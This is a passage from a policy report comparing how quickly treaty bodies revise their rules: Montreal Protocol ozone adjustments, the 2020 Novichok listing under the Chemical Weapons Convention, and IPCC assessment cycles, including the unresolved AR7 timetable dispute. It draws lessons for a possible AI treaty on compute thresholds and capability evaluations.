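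The two-thirds majority must also meet a second condition, which governments have changed once. Originally, the majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the largest consumers could block a change together. Under an amendment agreed in London in 1990 (text published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme), it must instead include more than half of the developing countries that get extra time to comply and more than half of the other parties, so neither group can outvote the other. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may make it harder for a single government to hold out.

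Adding a new substance is slower, because the parties have to amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting used both procedures on the same day. The adjustments, which turned the halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out, took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, entered into force in August 1992, after 25 months. In October 2016, governments agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. That amendment entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

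Between 1990 and 2007 the parties adopted six rounds of adjustments. The table's dates for ending use apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted.

| Adopted | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | End CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | End methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010; first limits on it for developing countries |
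| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | End methyl bromide by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | Reduce what developed countries may still produce for developing ones |
| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 | End most use of HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, by 2020, and by 2030 in developing countries |

Each time, the change took legal effect eight to ten months after adoption. Within about five years of signing a treaty to halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s, the parties had used this process to agree to eliminate them by 1996.

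The parties also received regular evidence on which to base the adjustments. Article 6 requires them to review the controls at least every four years, using assessments from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panels completed full assessments in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2006, each about a year before a round of adjustments. The technology panel also reports to governments every year on which substitutes are available, what they cost and whether requested exemptions are justified. The parties could therefore act on a new finding about substitutes without waiting for the next full assessment, as they did on methyl bromide in 1997.

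Four-year assessments suited the problem because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for around a century, so an estimate of their damage was still usable when diplomats met. Information about industry's alternatives changed fastest, and the annual reports covered it.

### Chemical weapons: Novichok and the objection from Moscow

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients. The lists did not change from 1997, when the convention entered into force, until 2020.

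An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. A majority of all parties must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a simpler way to change the schedules. Any party can send a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved, and it binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An unopposed proposal takes about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus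 fails.

Governments first used this route after an attempted murder. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. In late June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

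Soviet chemists developed Novichoks from the 1970s. Costanzi and Koblentz explain in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations on the convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. A former Soviet chemist later published the structures in a memoir. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify what they had read.

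Even after the Salisbury poisoning, the procedure took months to start. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the schedules needed changing, and Russia itself urged the Director-General to draft a change. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the delegations calling for a change did not fully appreciate that a member state had to propose it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the poisoning.

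From there the OPCW kept to its deadlines. The Director-General delivered his evaluation on day 59. On 14 January 2019, day 90, the Council recommended the proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Russia had submitted five proposals of its own, which the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) dates to 29 November 2018. The Council rejected them as a package in February, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five groups of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

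On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the conference in November. Russia asked to merge the texts, but the three Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the group of chemicals that had failed the evaluation, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

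The Director-General notified governments on 10 December, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). That was 600 days after the formal proposal and 27 months after the attack. Without the objections, the changes could have taken effect about eight months sooner. The objections did not block the proposal, even though the OPCW's members were bitterly divided at the time over Salisbury and Syria's use of chemical weapons.

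The longest delay came before anyone asked the OPCW to list Novichoks. Western governments had known about them for some twenty years by then, and the deadlines in Article XV did not cover that period.

### The three routes compared

The times are easier to compare if they are measured from the formal proposal. SOLAS, like the Montreal Protocol, requires six months' notice before a proposal can be adopted.

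| Change | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to legal effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS technical amendment | At least 6 months | Usually 18 to 24 months | At least 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | At least 6 months | 8 to 10 months | At least 14 months |
| Montreal Protocol amendment (London, 1990) | At least 6 months | 25 months, for states that ratified | At least 31 months |
| Novichok listing | 13 months | 6 months | 20 months |

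These updates were quick by the standards of multilateral diplomacy but slow compared with AI progress. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best AI systems would grow about 15-fold in the time the quickest ozone adjustment took, and about 45-fold in the time it took to list Novichok. Notice periods and waiting times account for much of the delay, and an AI treaty could set shorter ones. Governments would still need time to study a proposal and change their own laws.

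### Whether AI has anything comparable to list

A built-in revision procedure saves time only once the treaty exists. Governments had spent about 13 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention before anyone could use its quick procedure. They also need something definite to revise, such as a specification for a ship, a percentage cut from a baseline or the structure of a molecule. And they have to agree to be bound by future decisions, which they have done only with safeguards, such as the right to opt out in SOLAS, the double majority in the Montreal Protocol, and the right to object, which Russia used at the OPCW. A government that expects to lead in AI might want stronger safeguards than these, and each one would slow the procedure.

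Training compute is probably the best candidate for an AI limit, because it is a number that developers can estimate before they start training. The EU's AI Act already includes a compute threshold that the European Commission can revise. A treaty could also list types of AI chip, which are physical goods from a small number of manufacturers. The parties could update the list at an annual meeting, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the limits on CFCs. A treaty could limit AI despite its many legitimate uses, just as Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. The Convention's schedules can also cover variants in advance. Two of the 2020 entries cover families of molecules with side chains of up to ten carbon atoms in several positions, including many substances that perhaps nobody has ever made.

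But a molecule's toxicity doesn't change, whereas the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps rising as training methods improve. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year. After the 14 months that an ozone adjustment takes, a developer could match a model at the old threshold with about 3.6 times less compute, and after the 20 months of the Novichok listing with about six times less, so a new limit would already be out of date when it took effect. The parties could instead agree in advance on a threshold that falls every year unless they vote to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's limits were schedules of this kind. But a schedule for AI would depend on a forecast of efficiency, and if the forecast was wrong, the threshold would either miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones.

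Some changes would not fit the schedule. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more computing power after training, so a limit on training compute alone would miss part of what makes them capable. Regulating a new source of capability might be more like adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol than adjusting an existing limit, in which case it would need the slow route.

Governments could instead list dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert help with making a biological weapon. This is closer to what worries them, but it is much harder to test for. Laboratories working independently for the OPCW could agree on which chemical was in the Salisbury samples, but an AI model's capabilities depend on the tools and instructions it has been given, and evaluators may underestimate them. Evaluators also need access, and AI companies have their own reasons to withhold evidence about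 unreleased models, just as Western governments kept what they knew about Novichoks to themselves.

People can work around even an up-to-date list. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Kelle notes that the agent was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several chemicals that governments had just added. Using it was still illegal, because the convention's basic ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, listed or not.

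An AI treaty could copy that arrangement by banning certain uses outright and keeping a list only to decide which developers must report and admit inspectors. The ban would not go out of date when the technology changed. But the same kind of ban already covered Novichoks in 2018 and did not prevent the Salisbury attack, so governments would still want inspections, which would depend on the list.

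## 1988 to 2023: how the IPCC makes a report and why it takes years

Ozone negotiators could tighten their limits quickly, in part because expert panels kept sending them new evidence. The IPCC does the same job for climate negotiators, but more slowly. It finished its first full report 21 months after the panel first met, in August 1990. Each later report has taken longer than the one before, and the sixth, completed in March 2023, took almost seven and a half years.

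A full report has four parts. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers how to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings. Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment, published in August 2021, is a good example of why a report takes years.

### Working Group I's report, stage by stage

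The table draws mainly on the IPCC's *Preface* to the report and its launch press release, *Climate change widespread, rapid, and intensifying* (2021).

| Stage | Date | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Governments elect leaders for the cycle | October 2015 | – |
| Experts draft an outline in Addis Ababa | 1–5 May 2017 | – |
| Governments approve the outline in Montreal | 6–10 September 2017 | – |
| Working group leaders choose the authors | 29–30 January 2018 | 198 authors, 36 review editors |
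| Experts review the first draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 | 23,462 comments |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2 March–5 June 2020 | 51,387 comments |
| Literature cut-off | 31 January 2021 | More than 14,000 studies |
| Governments review the final draft of the summary | 4 May–20 June 2021 | 3,158 comments |
| Governments approve the summary line by line | 26 July–6 August 2021 | More than 186 hours of meetings |

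The IPCC began the scoping stage in September 2016 with a questionnaire asking governments which topics mattered to them. After governments approved the outline, they and observer organisations nominated authors. The authors were volunteers, and another 615 scientists contributed material at their request. Comments came from 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments. The authors had to answer every comment in writing, and review editors checked that they dealt with the comments properly. The IPCC published the answers.

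Authors attended the approval session to judge whether each change delegates wanted in the summary for policymakers was consistent with the chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole rather than approving them line by line. According to an IPCC factsheet (2021), acceptance means agreeing that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

Dropping government approval alone would hardly make the IPCC faster. Line-by-line approval is its most unusual procedure, but it took only two weeks of the 70 months between October 2015 and August 2021. The three formal reviews took about six and a half months, and the authors spent almost three years drafting, with much of that time going to answering review comments. The longest delay unrelated to writing or checking came at the start, when 28 months passed before the working group had any authors, though its leaders were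 also working on other IPCC reports during that time.

The literature cut-off came six months before publication, which is quite close for a report of this size, but governments had settled the chapter outline almost four years before they approved the summary. An AI panel that fixed its outline four years ago, in December 2022, would have done so within weeks of the release of ChatGPT and well before the first reasoning models. The panel could have cited recent studies, but it would have had to fit them into chapters designed for a different technology.

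The evidence in the synthesis report was even older by the time readers got it. Under the IPCC's rules, last amended in 2013, a synthesis report combines material from the other reports of its cycle. When the IPCC released the synthesis in March 2023, the newest physical science in Working Group I's report was almost 26 months old.

### Why the cycles have grown longer

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a climate news site's article on the next IPCC reports, gives the start and completion dates of all six cycles. The last column gives the time from the panel session that opened each cycle to its final report.

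| Cycle | Opened | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Synthesis | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | Jun 1990 | Jun 1990 | Aug 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | Oct 1995 | Oct 1995 | Dec 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Jan 2001 | Feb 2001 | Mar 2001 | Sep 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Feb 2007 | Apr 2007 | May 2007 | Nov 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
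| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Sep 2013 | Mar 2014 | Apr 2014 | Nov 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Aug 2021 | Feb 2022 | Apr 2022 | Mar 2023 | 7 years 5 months |

The usual figure of six to seven years therefore fits the recent cycles better than the early ones. Governments also wait longer between reports than the last column shows, because the IPCC pauses between cycles. The sixth synthesis report came out more than eight years after the fifth.

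In 1990 the IPCC had far fewer rules. Hughes describes in *The Politics of Approval* how Working Group I's summary went through a three-day meeting with delegates from 35 countries, scientists, environmental groups and representatives of the oil and coal industries. Participants remembered it as friendly, but the meeting on the overall synthesis was contentious. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Brazilians brought a new study disputing what the draft said about deforestation. The session ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowded onto the podium and shouting at each other.

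The panel made its procedures more formal after that. It added a consensus rule in 1991 and line-by-line approval in 1993. That year it also began to require at least one lead author from a developing country in every chapter. Houghton, Working Group I's co-chair, brought a 40-page summary to an early approval session, and delegates contested every line. The IPCC turned that text into a separate technical summary and gave governments a shorter text to approve.

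Later additions mostly followed scandals. In 2009 someone leaked emails between climate scientists, and soon afterwards the IPCC had to admit that its 2007 report had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. An outside review in 2010 led to new rules on correcting errors and on conflicts of interest. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) notes that the panel has usually changed in response to crises, and that the changes have added steps to writing and review. Its six authors are former members of the IPCC's technical support units, the small teams that run each working group's report.

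The number of climate papers also rose by more than 500% between the fourth report and the sixth, and the number of review comments by more than 260%, according to *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023). Author teams grew much less over the same period, and shrank between the fifth report and the sixth.

A larger workload and Covid-19 also delayed the sixth assessment. Governments had ordered three special reports and a methodology report as well as the usual four parts, more than in any previous cycle. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic just as the review of Working Group I's second draft began, and the IPCC extended that review from eight weeks to almost fourteen and the whole timetable by four months. In June 2020 the IPCC (2020) still planned to approve Working Group II's report in October 2021. By the May 2021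 timetable, it had moved approval to February 2022 and the literature cut-off from May to September 2021. The evidence was therefore hardly any older on publication day, but governments had to use the previous report for longer. Slade and colleagues add that disputes over who deserved credit as an author helped to delay the synthesis.

Governments have become slower to agree on a timetable. They needed seven months in the first cycle and 23 in the sixth, and they have still not agreed on one for the seventh.

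### What the time buys

One benefit is broad authorship. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, argued that many countries, especially developing ones, would not trust an assessment that their own scientists had no part in. Working Group I's authors and review editors came from 66 countries, and about 41% of its authors were from developing countries. Finding them takes time because governments have to nominate people and the working group's leaders must balance expertise, region, gender and experience.

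The IPCC's range of authors and sources has limits. Hughes calculates that about a third of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth cycles came from the United States, Germany and Britain. Only about 11 of the roughly 13,500 works that Working Group I cited were in a language other than English. Authors in poorer countries often struggled to get past journal paywalls, and the IPCC's own library service was so awkward that hardly anyone used it. A shorter timetable would probably make things harder for these authors. According to The Wire Science, an Indian news site, an informal IPCC group that looked at a shorter timetable also expected it to leave less time for new research and for linking the three working groups' findings.

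The long schedule also leaves time for checking. A serious mistake in a draft would be hard for almost 1,900 reviewers to miss, although the glacier error shows that it can happen. But some of the work is wasted. Authors told Connors and colleagues that the text changed so much between the first and second drafts that many of their written replies to reviewers became obsolete. They also complained about handling tens of thousands of comments in spreadsheets. The IPCC could check its findings just as well in less time if it had better software and did not require a reply to every comment on a first draft.

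The third benefit, government endorsement, is the hardest to get any other way. A government that has agreed on a sentence with the scientists can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that this mattered in the 2023 stocktake of progress under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. IPCC authors took part in the discussions, challenged some countries' arguments and used their reports to establish that the world had not done enough.

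Endorsing a report does not oblige governments to act on it, or even to welcome it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report. The findings did not change, though, and other governments kept using them.

Approval also affects what the summary says. Hughes explains that authors can reject changes that contradict their chapters, but that sentences can still become vaguer or disappear. Delegations care because the wording reappears in negotiations. For example, a table in the 2007 report showed how rich and developing countries might share emission cuts. It shaped the discussion at that year's climate conference in Bali, although negotiators ended up rejecting the approach. The closer a summary is to a negotiation,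 the more reason governments have to bargain over it. An AI panel whose findings affected competition between American and Chinese companies would face the same pressure.

### Calls for continuous updating

In September 2017, while governments were in Montreal approving the outlines for the sixth assessment, several prominent climate scientists said the process was too slow. Inside Climate News' *Has the UN Climate Assessment Process Become Obsolete?* (2017) quotes Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, calling it "obsolete, outdated, and a waste of experts' valuable time". Hayhoe said that knowledge of ice sheets, natural climate variability and the causes of extreme weather had "changed massively" since the literature cut-off for the fifth report, and that the IPCC would not reflect this until the sixth. She wanted authors to update chapters and figures one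 at a time as the science developed. Kevin Trenberth, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, had been asking for a continuous stream of climate information since 2013.

Andrew Weaver, who had worked on IPCC reports since the second assessment before entering Canadian politics, worried instead that the promise of a better report in a few years gave politicians an excuse to do nothing until it arrived. This is a version of the evidence dilemma that the institution makes worse, because a fixed publication date gives governments something to wait for. Continuous updates would remove that date, though politicians could presumably find other reasons to wait.

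The IPCC's head of communications, Jonathan Lynn, replied that nobody had worked out how to fit repeated rounds of drafting, comment and review into a continuous process. That is a real difficulty, but a much smaller one when governments don't have to approve every update, as the annual climate reports show.

Jim Skea, then co-chair of Working Group III and now chair of the IPCC, said that in 2015 the panel had considered replacing the sixth assessment with a larger number of special reports. Many governments objected, particularly those of developing countries, which had less capacity to produce comprehensive reports of their own. The panel agreed to do both.

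Connors and colleagues asked scientists who wrote the sixth report when Working Group I should publish its next one. The answers ranged from three years to twelve, and one person suggested replacing the reports with annual updates. Overall, the scientists preferred to wait for the next round of an international project in which research centres run their climate models on the same scenarios so that the results can be compared. Each round takes years, and a report published before it finished would contain less new information about the future climate. AI research has no such cycle, so an AI panel would gain much less by waiting.

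Slade and colleagues want a leaner process but are cautious about how to get it. They write that the sixth cycle pushed the IPCC and its authors "to breaking point" and that the panel should commission fewer reports. They suggest choosing topics before electing the leaders of the working groups, because electing three sets of leaders first more or less commits the panel to three very long reports. They would also use shared drafting software, and AI to help authors with the growing literature. Better handovers would also help, since almost all the staff leave at the end of a cycle and their replacements need time to learn the job.

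Most of this would make the work more bearable, and some would make it faster. But the former staff also want authors to have enough time to write, and they point out that the two eight-week government reviews limit how short the process can be. They avoid more radical proposals because 195 governments would have to agree, and in the staff's experience that usually means nothing changes.

### Special reports, annual indicators and the emissions gap

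Climate scientists already produce several kinds of faster report without waiting for the IPCC to reform, but they give something up in each to save time.

The IPCC's special reports each cover a single issue. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming and how to stay within it. The IPCC released the report 34 months later, in October 2018. An earlier special report, on how land use and forests affect carbon emissions, came out about two years after negotiators requested it in 1998.

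Special reports cover less than a full assessment but keep government endorsement, because they go through the same reviews and line-by-line approval. The 1.5°C report also prompted new research, since few scientists had studied that target before the Paris Agreement. But special reports take volunteers and staff away from full assessments, and the three in the sixth cycle are one reason that cycle took so long. 34 months is also fast only by the IPCC's standards. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best AI systems would grow almost 700-fold over that period.

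The *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a series scientists started in 2023, is much quicker than an IPCC assessment. Each year it recalculates some of the IPCC's most important figures using the methods of the sixth assessment. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) submitted the fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, to a journal on 14 April 2026 and published it on 11 June. Most of its data run to the end of 2025, less than six months before publication.

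The remaining carbon budget shows how useful this is. It is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC put it at 500 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes over the next six years, so a policymaker relying on the IPCC report would conclude that about 250 billion were left. Forster and colleagues estimate that only 130 billion were left, a little over three years of emissions at the current rate. Most of the difference comes from newer estimates of how much warming will follow as countries clean up air pollution, some of which cools the planet.

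The indicators cover twelve sets of measurements, and Forster and colleagues say they are not meant to be as broad as an IPCC report. More than 70 scientists from 17 countries worked on the latest edition, according to EU Reporter's *Climate change*, compared with the 66 countries represented in Working Group I. The two former co-chairs of Working Group I are among the authors, which gives the figures some standing, but only the journal's reviewers have checked them, and no government has agreed to them.

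The indicators can also be updated quickly because the IPCC had already settled how to measure human-caused warming, and Forster and colleagues do not reopen that question. When they repeated the IPCC's calculation for 2010–2019 with newer data, they got the same answer, 1.07°C. AI measurement is less settled. A new set of tasks alone cut METR's estimate of the doubling time by almost a fifth. An annual update on AI would have to keep revising its methods as well as its numbers, and readers would find it harder to tell real progress from a change in measurement.

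UNEP's annual Emissions Gap reports, which compare the emission cuts countries have promised with those needed to meet the Paris Agreement's goals, have a similar problem. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but 0.1°C of the drop came from a change of method. The figures for the latest year are also provisional. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP put global emissions in 2025 slightly below those of 2024 but could not tell whether they had really fallen.

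In return, governments hear important news early. The October 2026 edition of UNEP's Emissions Gap Report concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, says that UNEP now measures the gap against a new scenario, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and comes back down by 2100. The IPCC will not publish a full assessment of the same question for at least another year and a half.

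The Emissions Gap reports cover much less ground than an IPCC assessment, and governments can comment on them but do not approve them. In 2025, after the comment period had closed, the United States asked UNEP to remove American data from the report. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* (2025), UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, refused. At an IPCC approval session, the same objection could have held up the summary until the other delegations found a compromise. UNEP could publish without one, but the United States had never agreed to the report.

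## 2023 to December 2026: governments fail to agree the dates of the next IPCC reports

The IPCC opened its seventh assessment cycle in July 2023, when governments met in Nairobi and elected Jim Skea as chair. In each of the six earlier cycles, governments settled the dates of the main reports within 23 months. By December 2026, 41 months into the seventh, they had not agreed when the three working groups should publish their reports, although they had approved the outlines and the authors were well into drafting. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) takes its title from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters sit in on the closed talks.

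The remaining options all have Working Group I, on the physical science, reporting in April or May 2028. They differ by at most nine months on Working Group II's report on impacts and ten months on Working Group III's report on cutting emissions. These differences are a problem because November 2028 falls within those months.

### The global stocktake

In November 2028 governments are due to finish the second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress on climate change that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Countries are supposed to consider its conclusions when they write their next climate pledges. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 and drew heavily on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second began in November 2026 with a phase for collecting information. A technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and governments then negotiate the conclusions until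 that year's climate conference.

The stocktake takes place every five years and an IPCC cycle lasts six or seven, so their dates cannot stay aligned. The panel discussed this problem as early as 2017, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an article for the Third World Network, a group of NGOs that observes the talks. The panel considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options could not agree on one.

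If Working Group II publishes in 2029, the latest full IPCC assessment of climate impacts available to the stocktake will have a literature cut-off of September 2021 and an evidence age of more than seven years. Governments could turn to UNEP's annual reports, or to the IPCC's special report on cities, due in March 2027. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that a late report would also make room for "other sources of so-called science", because no other body's findings have the IPCC's formal standing in the negotiations.

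### A light cycle or a classical one

Governments first discussed the timetable in Istanbul in January 2024. They considered a paper with three possible programmes of work, based partly on submissions from 66 of the 195 member countries. The "light" programme had the usual assessment plus one special report and one methodology report, which tells countries how to count their emissions. The "classical" programme allowed up to two of each. A third option would have replaced the assessment with a set of special reports, but nearly all the countries that responded wanted to keep the assessment.

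The paper's scorecard supported some of the objections that governments later raised to a fast timetable. The light programme was quicker, but it left too little time to involve under-represented communities and somewhat restricted how much new research the authors could use. The classical programme had neither problem. The scorecard showed that special reports would be the only IPCC reports ready for the stocktake under all three programmes. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an account of the Istanbul meeting, reproduces the scorecard.

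Skea told Carbon Brief that most governments came to Istanbul wanting something useful for the stocktake. He said the IPCC could either write a second special report in time and let the working groups finish later, or drop that report and speed up the working groups. Governments dropped the second special report and settled on one special report, two methodology reports and a synthesis report by late 2029, which Skea considered closer to "light" than to "classical". But a few countries, chiefly Saudi Arabia, China and India according to one participant, would not accept 2028 for the working group reports, and the session ended without dates for them.

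In hindsight this was a poor bargain for the countries that cared most about the stocktake, because they gave up a second special report without securing the faster timetable that was supposed to replace it. The IPCC's paper estimated that a special report takes three to three and a half years, so one ordered in Istanbul could have been ready by mid-2027, around the start of the technical assessment. However, governments had not agreed on a topic, and the same opponents might have delayed that report too.

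### From Istanbul to Addis Ababa

The table draws on the IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) up to the Bangkok meeting and on Carbon Brief's reporting after that.

| Session | Outcome for the timetable |
|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Synthesis report due by late 2029; no dates for the working groups |
| Sofia, July–August 2024 | Deferred |
| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Outlines approved; authors may start work in 2025; dates deferred |
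| Lima, October 2025 | Revised timetable rejected; authors may continue in 2026; dates deferred |
| Bangkok, March 2026 | No agreement on how to settle the dispute |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | Seven options reduced to four; session suspended without a budget for 2027 |
| Online, December 2026 | Partial budget for 2027; dates deferred to Singapore, March 2027 |

The Hangzhou session finished more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In Lima the IPCC first proposed approving the three reports in May, June and July 2028. After objections, two of the working group co-chairs revised the proposal, moving the Working Group II report to July and the Working Group III report to September, and lengthening the reviews. Grenada called the result "a compromise of a compromise". Russia, India, China, Saudi Arabia and others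 still refused it.

Governments spent most of the week in Addis Ababa on procedure and opening positions. Serious bargaining began only on the second-to-last day and produced these four options.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Finished before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | I and II |
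| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | I only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 is the timetable that governments rejected in Lima, and option 3 came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested finishing all three reports by April 2028, but that proposal was dropped before the week ended.

Even options 1 and 4 would deliver only Working Group I's report before the stocktake's technical assessment ends in June 2028. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief in spring 2026 that this was already rather late. He said the reports needed to be available by the time governments began collecting information, or some countries would complain that they had too little time to read them.

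### The case for 2028

Most governments want all three reports in 2028. They include small island states such as Vanuatu and Grenada, many of the least developed countries, and European governments such as France and the Netherlands. They mainly argue that the Paris Agreement requires countries to use the best available science in the stocktake, and that the following one will not finish until 2033. Vanuatu said in Lima that a delay would deprive countries of important information before major negotiations. A report on impacts and adaptation would be of little use to a low-lying island if it arrived five months after the decisions.

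The scientists leading the reports also recommend 2028. In earlier cycles governments routinely followed such advice, as Øvrebø (2026) notes in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, an article for the Norwegian site Energi og Klima. The uncertainty is hard on the volunteer authors, who don't know how long they have signed up for. Skea's options paper for Addis Ababa listed the loss of authors and ageing literature among the risks of a longer cycle, though Russia thought both were minimal.

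Supporters deny that the schedule is rushed. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that the whole cycle would last about six and a half years, similar to the previous two. Saint Kitts and Nevis added that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last one, and Luxembourg noted that the pandemic had delayed the last one.

That is true of the cycle as a whole, but the authors have less time than it suggests, because the working groups did not choose them until August 2025. Working Group I has about 33 months from choosing its authors to approval. In the sixth cycle it had 42, or about 38 without the pandemic delay. Every option gives Working Group I roughly the same deadline, so governments are not disputing it. The options differ more for Working Group III, which would have 37 months under option 1 and 47 under option 3.

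### The case for 2029

India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Russia have argued most persistently for later dates, with support from China, South Africa, Algeria and others. Their strongest argument is that the faster timetables put too much strain on the officials who review the drafts, because the review periods for different reports overlap with each other and with UN climate meetings. Small environment ministries, unlike large ones, may have to give all the drafts to the same few people. China said in Istanbul that the sixth cycle had already placed a heavy burden on officials from developing countries.

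An early literature cut-off is also likely to exclude more work by researchers in poorer countries, who face more obstacles to publishing in academic journals. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, has said the timetable does not leave developing countries enough time to do research and publish it. In Lima, Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser". India told the Addis Ababa session that its concerns were about the participation of scientists from these countries and were "not mechanical or logistical".

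These governments also argue that the stocktake should not set the IPCC's dates. India called it "extraneous" to the panel's work, and Saudi Arabia said the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying one process. Skea cited a provision in the rules that sessions should be coordinated with other international meetings "to the extent possible", which encourages alignment but does not require it.

But many of the countries with the fewest officials want the reports sooner. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, noted that small island states and many of the least developed countries had not complained about the review periods. They may find the extra work a burden and still think timely reports are worth it, but their preference makes it hard for India or Saudi Arabia to speak for poorer countries in general. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Lima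 that both camps cited the inclusion of developing countries in their arguments.

It is also unclear how much nine or ten months would help. A researcher who cannot afford journal fees or get past paywalls will have the same problem in 2029. Better access to journals and help for understaffed ministries would address these problems more directly. The panel can also broaden its authorship without changing its deadlines, and developing countries already supply 52% of Working Group III's authors this cycle.

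### The charge of deliberate delay

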